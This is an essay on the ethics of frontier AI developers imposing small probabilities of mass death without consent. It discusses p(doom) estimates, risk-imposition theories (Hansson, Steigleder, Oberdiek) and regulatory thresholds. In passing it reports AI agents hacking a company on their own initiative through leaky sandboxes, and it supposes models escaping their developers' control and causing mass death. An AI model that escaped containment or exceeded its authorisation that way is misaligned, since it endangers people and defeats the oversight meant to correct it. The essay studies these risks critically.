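# The ethics of imposing small probabilities of mass death on people who have not consented

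## What is being risked, by whom, and how likely people say it is

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. Its usual examples are small in scale, such as a driver in a hurry or a factory upstream of a village. The same question now arises about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of their staff and many outside researchers believe the technology could cause mass death, meaning the death of a large share of humanity or all of it. Almost none of the people who may be in danger have agreed to the risk.

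In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would decline. He then turns to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5.

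The taxi passengers know the odds, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The stakes are also far larger in the AI case, with eight billion lives at risk instead of four, and the benefit is whatever good a widely used AI system does instead of five minutes. The taxi driver asks permission, while Häggström writes that Altman has asked very few people or perhaps none.

Häggström thinks all of these differences strengthen the duty of restraint. That is plausible for the missing permission but less clear for the rest. An unknown probability may be below 1% as easily as above it, so it favours restraint only if people should also be careful when they do not know the odds. The larger stakes include larger total benefits as well as larger harms. A taxi driver with eight billion passengers would still be offering each of them five minutes for a 1% risk of death, and a useful AI system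 probably offers its users more than that. Häggström could reply that the death of everyone also prevents all later generations, but he calls that argument an impractical detour.

### Risk imposition, and what "probability" means

A risk imposition is an act that raises the probability that someone else suffers harm. A taxi driver who jumps a bridge with passengers in the car imposes a risk on them even if the car lands safely. The driver would still be imposing a risk if they had agreed to the jump, though their agreement might affect whether it was wrong.

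Most forecasts of AI catastrophe cover the whole industry, but the risk that one company imposes is only what its work adds to the risk that would have existed otherwise. That addition may be small if rivals would build the same thing a few months later, or large if the company's progress speeds up everyone else. Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the developers' likely motives, and adds that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 outside experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave the most responsibility to companies that build general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable.

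"Probability" is harder to define. It can mean the agent's degree of belief, which here is how likely the driver thinks a crash is. It can also mean how likely a crash is on the available evidence, whatever the driver thinks, or a long-run frequency, the share of such jumps that end in the canal.

Frequencies work well for cars but badly for AI, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to count. If risk depended only on the agent's belief, a driver who had talked himself into total confidence would impose no risk, and two engineers doing identical work would impose different risks on everyone else if one was frightened and the other serene. The evidential reading avoids both problems, so "probability" is used in that sense from here on. Belief still matters for blame, because someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in ten and carries on is more blameworthy than someone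 who sincerely and reasonably thinks it is negligible.

Häggström's historical precedent shows how widely the readings can differ. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead. Physicists now know that ignition could not have happened, so its frequency over any number of tests would have been zero. But the evidence in 1945 supported a probability above zero, and the people in charge had to justify taking that risk. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's release of GPT-5 without catastrophe does not show that the decision carried no risk at the time.

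The drawback of the evidential reading of probability is that no instrument measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The published numbers are all beliefs of some kind, but they are useful clues to what the evidence supports because the people who hold them have studied it.

### The estimates

People in the field call an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe "p(doom)". At a conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, was asked for his. He said he hated the term, then gave two percentages (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), posted his own estimate on X in support of a colleague who had just resigned. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (The Next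 Web, 2026) stressed that this was a personal estimate and not a company forecast. Hubinger was talking about future systems and considers the current risks low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Hubinger's estimate beside that of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, disagreed completely in an interview with Forlini (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). An essay in New Humanist cites an older survey of AI experts.

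| Who | When | Figure | Event it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (survey) | 2023 | 5% (median) | Superintelligence, if achieved, causes extinction or permanent human disempowerment within 100 years | New Humanist |
| Olle Häggström | August 2025 | "double-digit percentages" | AI wipes out humanity; no date | Häggström |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no definition, no date | Axios |
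| Panel of 272 experts | Late 2025 | 21.5% for the top-rated risk; at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, by 2030, without new mitigations | Saeri and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported September 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction; no date | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | The Next Web |
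| Yann LeCun | October 2026 | None; not worried "at all" | AI wipes out humanity | Forlini |

Averaging this column would be a mistake because the events differ too much. A $100 billion loss that killed nobody would count as a catastrophe on the expert panel's scale. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same period. Adding up the panel's 24 figures would also be a mistake, because the researchers never asked how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated.

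Amodei's estimate is the vaguest. He gave 25% to things going really badly and 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves nothing for a mixed result and suggests that he was speaking loosely. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the 25% to include badly misused AI and threats to societal systems as well as existential risks. New Humanist quotes his earlier range of 10% to 25% as the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", while Häggström treats it as an estimate of the risk that Altman has called "lights out for all of us". Extinction is one form of mass death, and mass death is one way for things to go very badly, so a person could consistently give 25% to things going very badly and 1% to extinction.

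The estimates also rest on different conditions. The survey figure is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and the panel's is conditional on business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, the panel's figure for the top-rated risk, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, fell from 21.5% to 12%. The estimates are also not independent, because many of the people giving them have read the same arguments and talked to one another.

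Still, many of the probabilities called "small" in this debate are small only in the sense that the event is less likely than not. Hubinger's figure, at face value, implies at least 800 million expected deaths (the number of deaths an event would cause, multiplied by its probability). Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Every figure in the table is at least 5%, and most are at least 10%, compared with the 1% risk in Häggström's taxi, though not all of them are for mass death.

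### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics object to the numbers themselves. The engineer Jake Gold, in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), argues that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that both are missing here. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates could draw on population data, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, and no field has a track record of predicting one, so a figure like 10% reflects prior opinion and judgement. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and thinks people should warn about them, but he writes, "Warning people does not require a made-up probability." Hinton partly agrees, having told CNN that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

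Other critics think the true probability is low. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from having a motive to killing every human. This is a fair challenge to estimates of extinction, but a weaker one to estimates of mass death, because killing a billion people is much easier than killing the last survivors on every continent. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Häggström appeals to the opposite view, that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, and Franzen gives little reason to think that greater intelligence would make an AI kinder. Franzen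 is more afraid of people using AI to kill other people, which could also cause mass death.

LeCun bases his case partly on his reading of recent incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked of them, that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such failures are "totally preventable". He may well be right about all of this, but the fact that a company could have prevented a failure and didn't is hardly evidence that another is improbable.

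Critics also object to the effect that talk of extinction has on public debate. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that such talk draws attention away from harms already happening, and points to conflicts of interest when technology leaders run the ethical discussion. New Humanist warns of a moral panic in which experts "pluck statistics from the ether" and legislators rush through laws that are hard to undo. Even if both worries are justified, they do not change the probability of mass death.

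The main reply to Gold is that not knowing a probability does not make it zero, which is a much more confident estimate than 10%. If the evidence is too thin to support Hubinger's view, it is also too thin to support LeCun's reported view that the risk is lower than that of an asteroid strike. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would call for urgent investigation and precautions.

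The reply has a limit, because ignorance does not make the probability 1% either. Anyone can invent a catastrophe that nobody can rule out, and most such inventions deserve no attention. AI is different because there are actual arguments for the danger. Häggström argues in outline that people can build a machine far better than humans at whatever taking over the world requires, that they may do so fairly soon, and that unless they succeed in aligning its goals with human values, it may pursue other goals at human expense. He considers the timing the most open to reasonable debate, and he supports the last step with experiments in which current models misbehave despite their developers' efforts to stop it.

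Suppose a sceptic gives each of these three steps a one-in-four chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and gives the same chance to the step that Marcus finds missing, from a hostile machine to the death of everyone. The chance of everyone dying is then 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.4%, which amounts to some 31 million expected deaths. The inputs are invented, so the result is not an estimate of the real risk, but it shows that moderate doubt at every step does not bring the total close to zero. To get there, a sceptic has to confidently reject at least one step, and this is where LeCun and Hubinger disagree.

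The evidence probably supports a range from some fraction of 1% to somewhat above 10%, with little reason to prefer one estimate in that range over another. A moral argument about frontier AI is therefore not much use if it works only when the probability is 25%, or only when it is one in a million.

### Four features that make the case hard

The harm is correlated and irreversible, it falls on everyone, and its probability is disputed. Everyday risks sometimes have one or two of these features, but few risks have all four. Each feature creates a different problem for the usual ways of justifying a risk.

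A perfectly correlated risk harms either everyone exposed to it or no one. Suppose that each of eight billion people faces a 1% chance of death. If the risks are independent, as they roughly are in road traffic, about 80 million people die, with a standard deviation of only about nine thousand. If the risks are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. Each person's chance of death and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. But independent risks produce a steady stream of deaths, which regulators can learn from and insurers can compensate, while a perfectly correlated risk gives regulators no earlier deaths to learn from before the event that kills everyone.

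A regulator can withdraw a drug after the first deaths, and the survivors can sue. Extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake or seek compensation, and mass death short of extinction might leave no working courts. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. Axios quotes him as writing that "most people could die" in that case.

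The risk also reaches people who have no dealings with the companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than 10% of people across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America were using AI, but non-users would die too. The developers are also risking their own lives, which is some evidence that they are sincere but gives them no authority to accept the gamble for others. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, has put the risk as high as 20% and said in 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", as Axios reported. Other people whose lives are at risk may not feel the same way.

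Disputes about how risky an ordinary product is tend to shrink as accidents and trials accumulate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Häggström would resolve it by requiring developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model, which he thinks they have so far failed to do. A developer that goes ahead acts on its own estimate of the risk, and people who think the risk is higher are also exposed to it.

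## Why exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows

Suppose a frontier developer starts a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Given the evidence its engineers have, there is a 1% chance that the model will escape their control and cause mass death. The model turns out to be harmless, and nobody outside the company learns of the danger, so no outsider dies, loses money or even worries. If the company wronged these people at all, it did so simply by putting them at risk.

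A pure risk, a term from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks", is one that never turns into the harm it threatens and that the people at risk never know about. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, gives an example involving one person at risk. Shooter creeps into the room of her sleeping housemate, Target, plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her, and hears a click. Shooter never does it again. If Target finds out the next morning, she may panic or buy a lock, but those effects come later and might never happen. Bowen expects everyone to agree that what Shooter did matters morally even without them, though it is harder to explain why.

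### The problem of paralysis

It is hard to explain the wrong done to Target by saying that her right not to be killed includes a right not to be exposed to any chance of being killed. Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that such a right would forbid far too much. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that someone there will die. Thomson's example was a gas stove, which could explode and kill a neighbour. If everyone could veto every risk that others create, Hansson writes, the result would be "a society of stalemates".

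The opposite view is that people have rights only against harm, so a risk that causes no harm wrongs nobody. On this view, Shooter did not wrong Target. Hansson discusses a related view called actualism, which judges an act by its actual outcome. For example, suppose an engineer lets a heavy transport cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. An actualist has to conclude that she acted rightly, but could not have told her beforehand what to do.

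A developer that defends its secret run by pointing out that nothing happened is arguing like an actualist. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, gives a good counterexample. Smith picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger, and it turns out to be empty. Smith should not have done it, because the evidence beforehand is what counts, as with the first nuclear test. Thomson disagreed because she thought that what people ought to do depended on the actual facts. But a duty that people can identify only afterwards is little help to an engineer deciding whether to start a run.

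A compromise would be to say that people have a right against large risks but not against small ones. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how slight the probability of a rights-violating harm could be before imposing it no longer violated a right. He doubted that anyone who takes rights seriously could answer with a number. As Hansson recounts, the tradition Nozick had in mind holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities should be. (Nozick also considered letting people impose risks if they pay for them, which is a question about compensation.)

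Hansson accepts that a small chance of a great harm need not be treated like a small harm that is certain. But he objects that a theory of rights gives no way to decide how probable a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's right. Any such limit would also be easy to evade. If it were one in a thousand, a developer could divide a run with a 1% risk into a hundred stages, each with a risk of one in ten thousand, and no stage would violate anyone's right.

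According to Bowen, Thomson saw the appeal of the thesis that people have rights against all impositions of risk, but rejected it. On her view, the secret run infringed nobody's right against risk, because there is no such right, though the developer might still have acted badly in some other way. This avoids paralysis, but it leaves Target without the complaint she most obviously seems to have, that Shooter had no right to gamble with her life.

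### Whether a risk is already a harm

Target's complaint would be easy to explain if a risk were itself a harm. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one on them leaves them worse off. She distinguishes this "risk harm" from the "outcome harm" that may follow. On her view, the secret run harmed about eight billion people, even though none of them noticed.

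Bowen replies that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm. He gives the example of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. If it snows but Dan never goes skiing, the snow has done him no good. Similarly, if Target never gets shot, being put at risk against her wishes has not made her life go any worse. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends an account like Finkelstein's but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

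Another of Bowen's objections applies to every version of the view. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm. One person faces a 50% risk of it and another a 25% risk, and both receive the shock. If being at risk is itself a harm, in proportion to the probability, the first person suffers 150 units and the second 125, although their injuries are identical. Finkelstein answers that the outcome harm absorbs the risk harm, so that each suffers 100. But the risk had already made the first person 50 units worse off and the second 25, so the same shock would add 50 units of harm for the first and 75 for the second, which is also odd.

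Stephen Perry denies that risks are harms because, as Steigleder summarises him, talk of risk reflects the limits of human knowledge. Suppose a workplace toxin makes 25% of the men who breathe it seriously ill. If the illness depends on some bodily trait, each worker either has the trait or lacks it, and the toxin does not harm a worker who lacks it. Perry later softened this view, because a toxin may also leave hidden damage that makes every worker more vulnerable. The secret run left no such damage in anyone. If the model was always going to be harmless, then on Perry's original argument, running it did not harm the people outside.

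Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can be wrong. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) he distinguishes a person's core interest in not being injured from a derived, second-order interest in not being put at risk of injury. Rights can protect both interests, so the secret run could have wronged everyone without harming anyone. But as Steigleder notes, Perry would need to show that the derived interest is strong enough to impose a duty on other people.

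Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that the harm view fails however one understands probability. If a risk is a degree of belief, it exists only in the mind of the person imposing it, and Shooter's belief does nothing to Target. The evidential probability used for the secret run is a fact about what the engineers' evidence supports, and that fact also changes nothing in the life of a stranger in Lagos.

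Rowe asks when the harm of a risk begins if the risk is an objective feature of the world. In his example, a lottery machine with twenty balls fires a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that it will draw a different ball. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so it is hard to believe that the risk is harming him.

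In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that objective probability is best understood as the judgement of an ideal reasoner who knows as much as it is possible to know. If perfect prediction is possible, the probability that the machine would draw number 13 was zero and Adam was never at risk, so the example does not show that risk is harmless. If perfect prediction is impossible, Adam's guardian may have good reason to pay. This answers Rowe's example but raises a problem for the case of the secret run. Whether the run harmed anyone would depend on whether an ideal reasoner could have foreseen that the model was harmless, which the engineers cannot know. If an ideal reasoner could have foreseen it, the engineers are in the same position as Smith, who plainly did something wrong even though his pistol was empty.

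In *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017), Adriana Placani makes the narrower claim that shooting at someone and missing sets back the victim's interest in dignity, because it treats them as a target. Bowen objects that putting people at risk is disrespectful only if there is already a duty not to do it, so the disrespect cannot explain the duty.

Her argument also does not settle the case of the secret run, because it covers risks that someone imposes in order to cause harm, whereas the developer wants a better model and would be horrified by a catastrophe. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, but she does not try to work out which ones do. Her argument could perhaps be extended to the developer, since gambling with billions of people's lives without considering them shows a kind of contempt. But that contempt would consist in ignoring something the developer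 already owed them, which is Bowen's point again.

### Whether a risk takes away options

John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them because it limits their autonomy, their ability to shape their own life by choosing among enough acceptable options. Someone who hides a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from people who never go that way or hear of the trap. A drunk driver likewise takes away safe options from nearby motorists, who could die if they changed lanes at the wrong moment.

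Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, describes a case that does not fit. A surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. It could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient chooses to do will change the odds. The surgeon has put the patient in great danger without making any particular option less safe. Placani imagines someone shooting at a person in a coma, who has no freedom of movement to lose, and Bowen makes a similar point about Target, who was asleep.

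The secret run is like the sponge, except that it endangers everyone on Earth. If the model had caused mass death, it would have made little difference whether a farmer in Bangladesh had planted rice or jute that spring, or moved to Dhaka. He had no safer choice, whereas someone on a path with a trap could still walk safely on the rest of it. So the account fits small, local dangers best and has trouble with the largest ones.

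Oberdiek could reply that the run threatened every option at once. But threatening to take away people's future choices is different from taking them away, as Bowen argues, and Target still had all of hers when she woke up. Losing an option also doesn't always matter much. Steigleder points out that roadworks close off parts of a pavement too, and nobody minds as long as the holes are visible and fenced. A trap is worse because someone may fall into it. The lost option matters because of this danger, so it can hardly explain why imposing the danger is wrong.

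### A right that others can override

Hansson explains the wrong by appeal to a right rather than a hidden injury. He holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which stands unless something overrides it. The question is then when it may be overridden. This approach can permit ordinary risky activities without setting a threshold below which risks don't count. Driving affects pedestrians' rights but may be justified, while Shooter has no justification.

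Hansson allows people to exchange risks. A driver puts others at risk, they put the driver at risk, and all of them are better off for being allowed to drive. A simpler rule would allow any risk that a greater benefit outweighs, but it would let a factory endanger its neighbours because people elsewhere in the country gained more than the neighbours lost. Requiring each risk to bring a greater benefit to every person exposed would be too strict, since it would forbid a stranger's car journey that does nothing for the people along the route.

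The exchange can involve different activities. Someone may live near a factory whose product they never buy, and use a product whose factory endangers people elsewhere. So Hansson widens the rule to cover any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But this wider rule would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore also requires the system to be equitable, giving each exposed person a fair share of the advantages.

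On this view, a developer that carries out the secret run without meeting these conditions wrongs everybody outside the company, even though it harms none of them. It also has to justify the risk to each person separately. In Hansson's terms, it must give sufficient reasons why "Ms. Smith" in particular should be exposed to the risk, not just show that the risk as a whole is worth taking.

The conditions are a weak point because they are vague. Steigleder doubts an earlier version of the idea, from Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), because it is hard to tell whether all the different risks people impose on one another balance out. Simple reciprocity is no better, since some pedestrians never drive and so don't impose the same risk in return. Hansson also says little about why the right exists.

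Steigleder tries to fill that gap. If other people have a duty not to destroy someone's life or health, he argues, they cannot be free to risk it for no good reason. But people who impose risks have rights too, and a ban on all risky acts would leave them hardly able to act. He therefore generally permits risks of minor harm, and risks of serious harm to single individuals when the person acting can control them. That covers careful driving, whether or not the pedestrian owns a car. He forbids risks that could kill a great many people, even if they appear controllable, unless there is a sufficient reason to impose them, so the secret run is wrong by default.

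This answer is the most convincing because it explains why pulling the trigger wrongs someone even if the chamber is empty, without implying that everyone who cooks or drives does wrong. But it depends heavily on what counts as a "sufficient reason".

### Whether frontier AI could be a fair exchange

The people at risk from a frontier training run do not impose comparable risks on the developer. A bus driver in Nairobi endangers some pedestrians in Nairobi but hardly anyone in San Francisco, and she could not cause mass death by driving badly. She may in principle be as free as anyone to train a frontier model, but she cannot use that freedom without billions of dollars. It would not help if more people could use it. Society can survive millions of people driving, but if a hundred organisations each carried out one training run with an independent 1% chance of mass death, the chance of at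 least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

Under Hansson's wider rule, she can receive something else in return. AI might give her better medicine or cheaper goods, and she could benefit from a new drug without ever using a chatbot, so the low rates of AI use in much of Africa do not show that she would gain nothing. The benefits would have to be large, though. If the run adds one percentage point to her chance of dying early, medical advances could make up for it by lowering that chance by more than a point. This is possible, especially for people who are already old or ill. But such advances do not count in favour of the run if a safer and perhaps slower route would bring her much the same drugs.

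Fairness is harder to judge. In Hansson's two-class society, the workers face dangers that the upper class avoids. A risk of human extinction is shared, because the developer's chief executive would die along with the bus driver. The gains may be shared far less equally, since founders and shareholders can become enormously rich while the bus driver gets a somewhat better clinic. Because she bears the risk now, a developer that hopes for a fairer division later would need more than good intentions. It would need to point to something that makes that division likely, such as a tax or a binding commitment.

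The fair comparison is between the bus driver's prospects with this particular training run and without it, because she can have vaccines and electricity either way. A defender of AI might say that the relevant system is modern technology as a whole, which has left most people better off than their ancestors, but a system defined that broadly would excuse almost anything. A modern economy may need financial markets, to use Steigleder's example, and these inevitably put bystanders at some risk, but that does not justify every reckless trade.

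The developer's best remaining argument is probably that the run would prevent something worse, such as a less careful rival getting there first. Steigleder accepts some serious risks on such grounds, but only if there is no other way to avoid the greater danger and everyone affected ends up with better protection for their rights. The developer would have to show that rules binding both companies could not have stopped the rival, and that its own run did not simply make the rival hurry. It would be hard to show either while keeping the run secret.

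## How large a probability of mass death could be tolerable

If a developer needs a sufficient reason to impose a risk, the strength of the reason required depends partly on the size of the risk. The usual measure is expected deaths. There are about eight billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a 1% chance to 80 million, and a 10% chance to 800 million. Häggström calls 8,000 deaths "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he won't declare a one-in-a-million risk forbidden based on this calculation alone.

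Häggström accepts that the highest tolerable probability cannot be zero. Anyone who crosses a street might start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He guesses that the chance of this is above 10⁻³⁰, and he would not object to an AI model with the same chance of ending civilisation. This leaves open where the limit lies between 10⁻³⁰ and certainty.

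### When a tiny chance matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit lists ignoring tiny chances as a common mistake in moral arithmetic. He allows that it may be sensible to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but says a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Parfit also imagines reactors with a thousand components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. One such reactor would have a catastrophe about every three years on average, and a hundred would have one about every ten days, though engineers who treated each component's risk as zero would expect none.

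The opposite worry is that tiny chances of enormous outcomes could determine every decision. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can raise the promised reward until its size multiplied by its probability is worth more than the wallet. Pascal would still be making a mistake if he handed it over.

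Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes has implausible consequences. People who always multiply an outcome's value by its probability must sometimes give up a guaranteed good for an almost non-existent chance of a vast one. Those who refuse must either sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, or rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

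Pascal's mugging is a good reason to hesitate before banning a technology over a 10⁻³⁰ chance of disaster, and perhaps over a one-in-a-trillion chance. It matters less for frontier AI. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 1%, and this is generally considered reasonable. If the evidence supports a probability of disaster between a fraction of 1% and somewhat above 10%, ordinary ways of thinking about risk still apply.

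### What safety regulators allow

Regulators have put numbers on tolerable risk for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits the risk of death that any one person may face. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) puts the limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE treats an activity above the limit as unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

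Most activities stay far below these limits. In the late 1990s the use of gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain. A company within the limit must still keep the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, so it can break the rules by failing to remove a much smaller risk that it could have removed cheaply.

Other industries have stricter limits for single disasters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American standard that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

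A limit on individual risk is the same whether people would die separately or together. If everyone on Earth faced a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of dying in the same event, no one's risk would exceed HSE's limit for the public, although expected deaths would be 800,000 a year. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

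A 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an event that kills 50 people amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year. An event that killed eight billion people would need a probability of about 1 in 800 billion a year to match that figure. No frontier developer could come close to showing that its work is this safe.

But there are good reasons to doubt the extension. HSE wrote the criterion for a single major industrial site, and it does not imply that the limit should keep shrinking in proportion as the number of deaths rises to extinction. HSE does not even enforce risk reduction when the only concern is the number of people who could die at once. In such cases, its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites such as chemical works, asks companies to take cheap measures voluntarily.

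The extended limit is also far lower than the natural risk of extinction. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in a hundred million years. Suppose an AI system could deflect all such asteroids but had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing everyone. The system would reduce the risk of sudden extinction about tenfold, but the risk it imposed would still be nearly a thousand times the extended limit.

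The limit on individual risk is a better guide because it can be applied without being extended. A 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade is about 1% a year for each person, a hundred times what HSE allows for the public. Even a 0.1% chance over the decade would only just meet the limit, and the developer would still have to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further.

### Atmospheric ignition and Compton's threshold

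The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had no regulator to consult. Edward Teller raised the possibility at a Berkeley meeting in summer 1942, and Robert Oppenheimer took it to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's physics work in Chicago. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

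The threshold usually attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In her account, Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had done early calculations on the problem, rejected this story. He said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible and that nobody had computed any such probability. Buck may therefore have misunderstood something Compton said.

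If Compton held this view, he would have accepted about 7,000 expected deaths given the world's population in 1945, or 24,000 given today's. That is not obviously too many to prevent a Nazi victory. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test, so by then the reason for accepting the risk was much weaker. If the tolerable probability depends on the alternative, it should have been lower by the time of the test.

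A probability of three in a million is also only as reliable as the calculation behind it. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. If even one in a thousand careful safety arguments contains a serious mistake, a tiny calculated risk is weak evidence of how large the real risk is.

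AI developers are further from such precision than the physicists were. Häggström points to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The report concluded that GPT-4 "is probably not yet capable of" doing so and added that "further research is needed". "Probably not" is compatible with many probabilities, most of them far above three in a million.

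### The Faust parameter

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2%. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the actual risk. When pressed, he separately estimated the chance that the generative AI race would play a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%.

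Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI at the time, thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, and he supported going ahead with extreme caution. If he is right about both chances, the prospect of saving humanity is a much better argument for going ahead than the prospect of answering great questions. A 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Someone who cares deeply about mathematics and physics might accept that risk for themselves in exchange for answers, but most of the people who would share the risk have other priorities.

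Häggström's main objection is that the risks accumulate. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If every release independently had that risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 equally risky releases, each one could have a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

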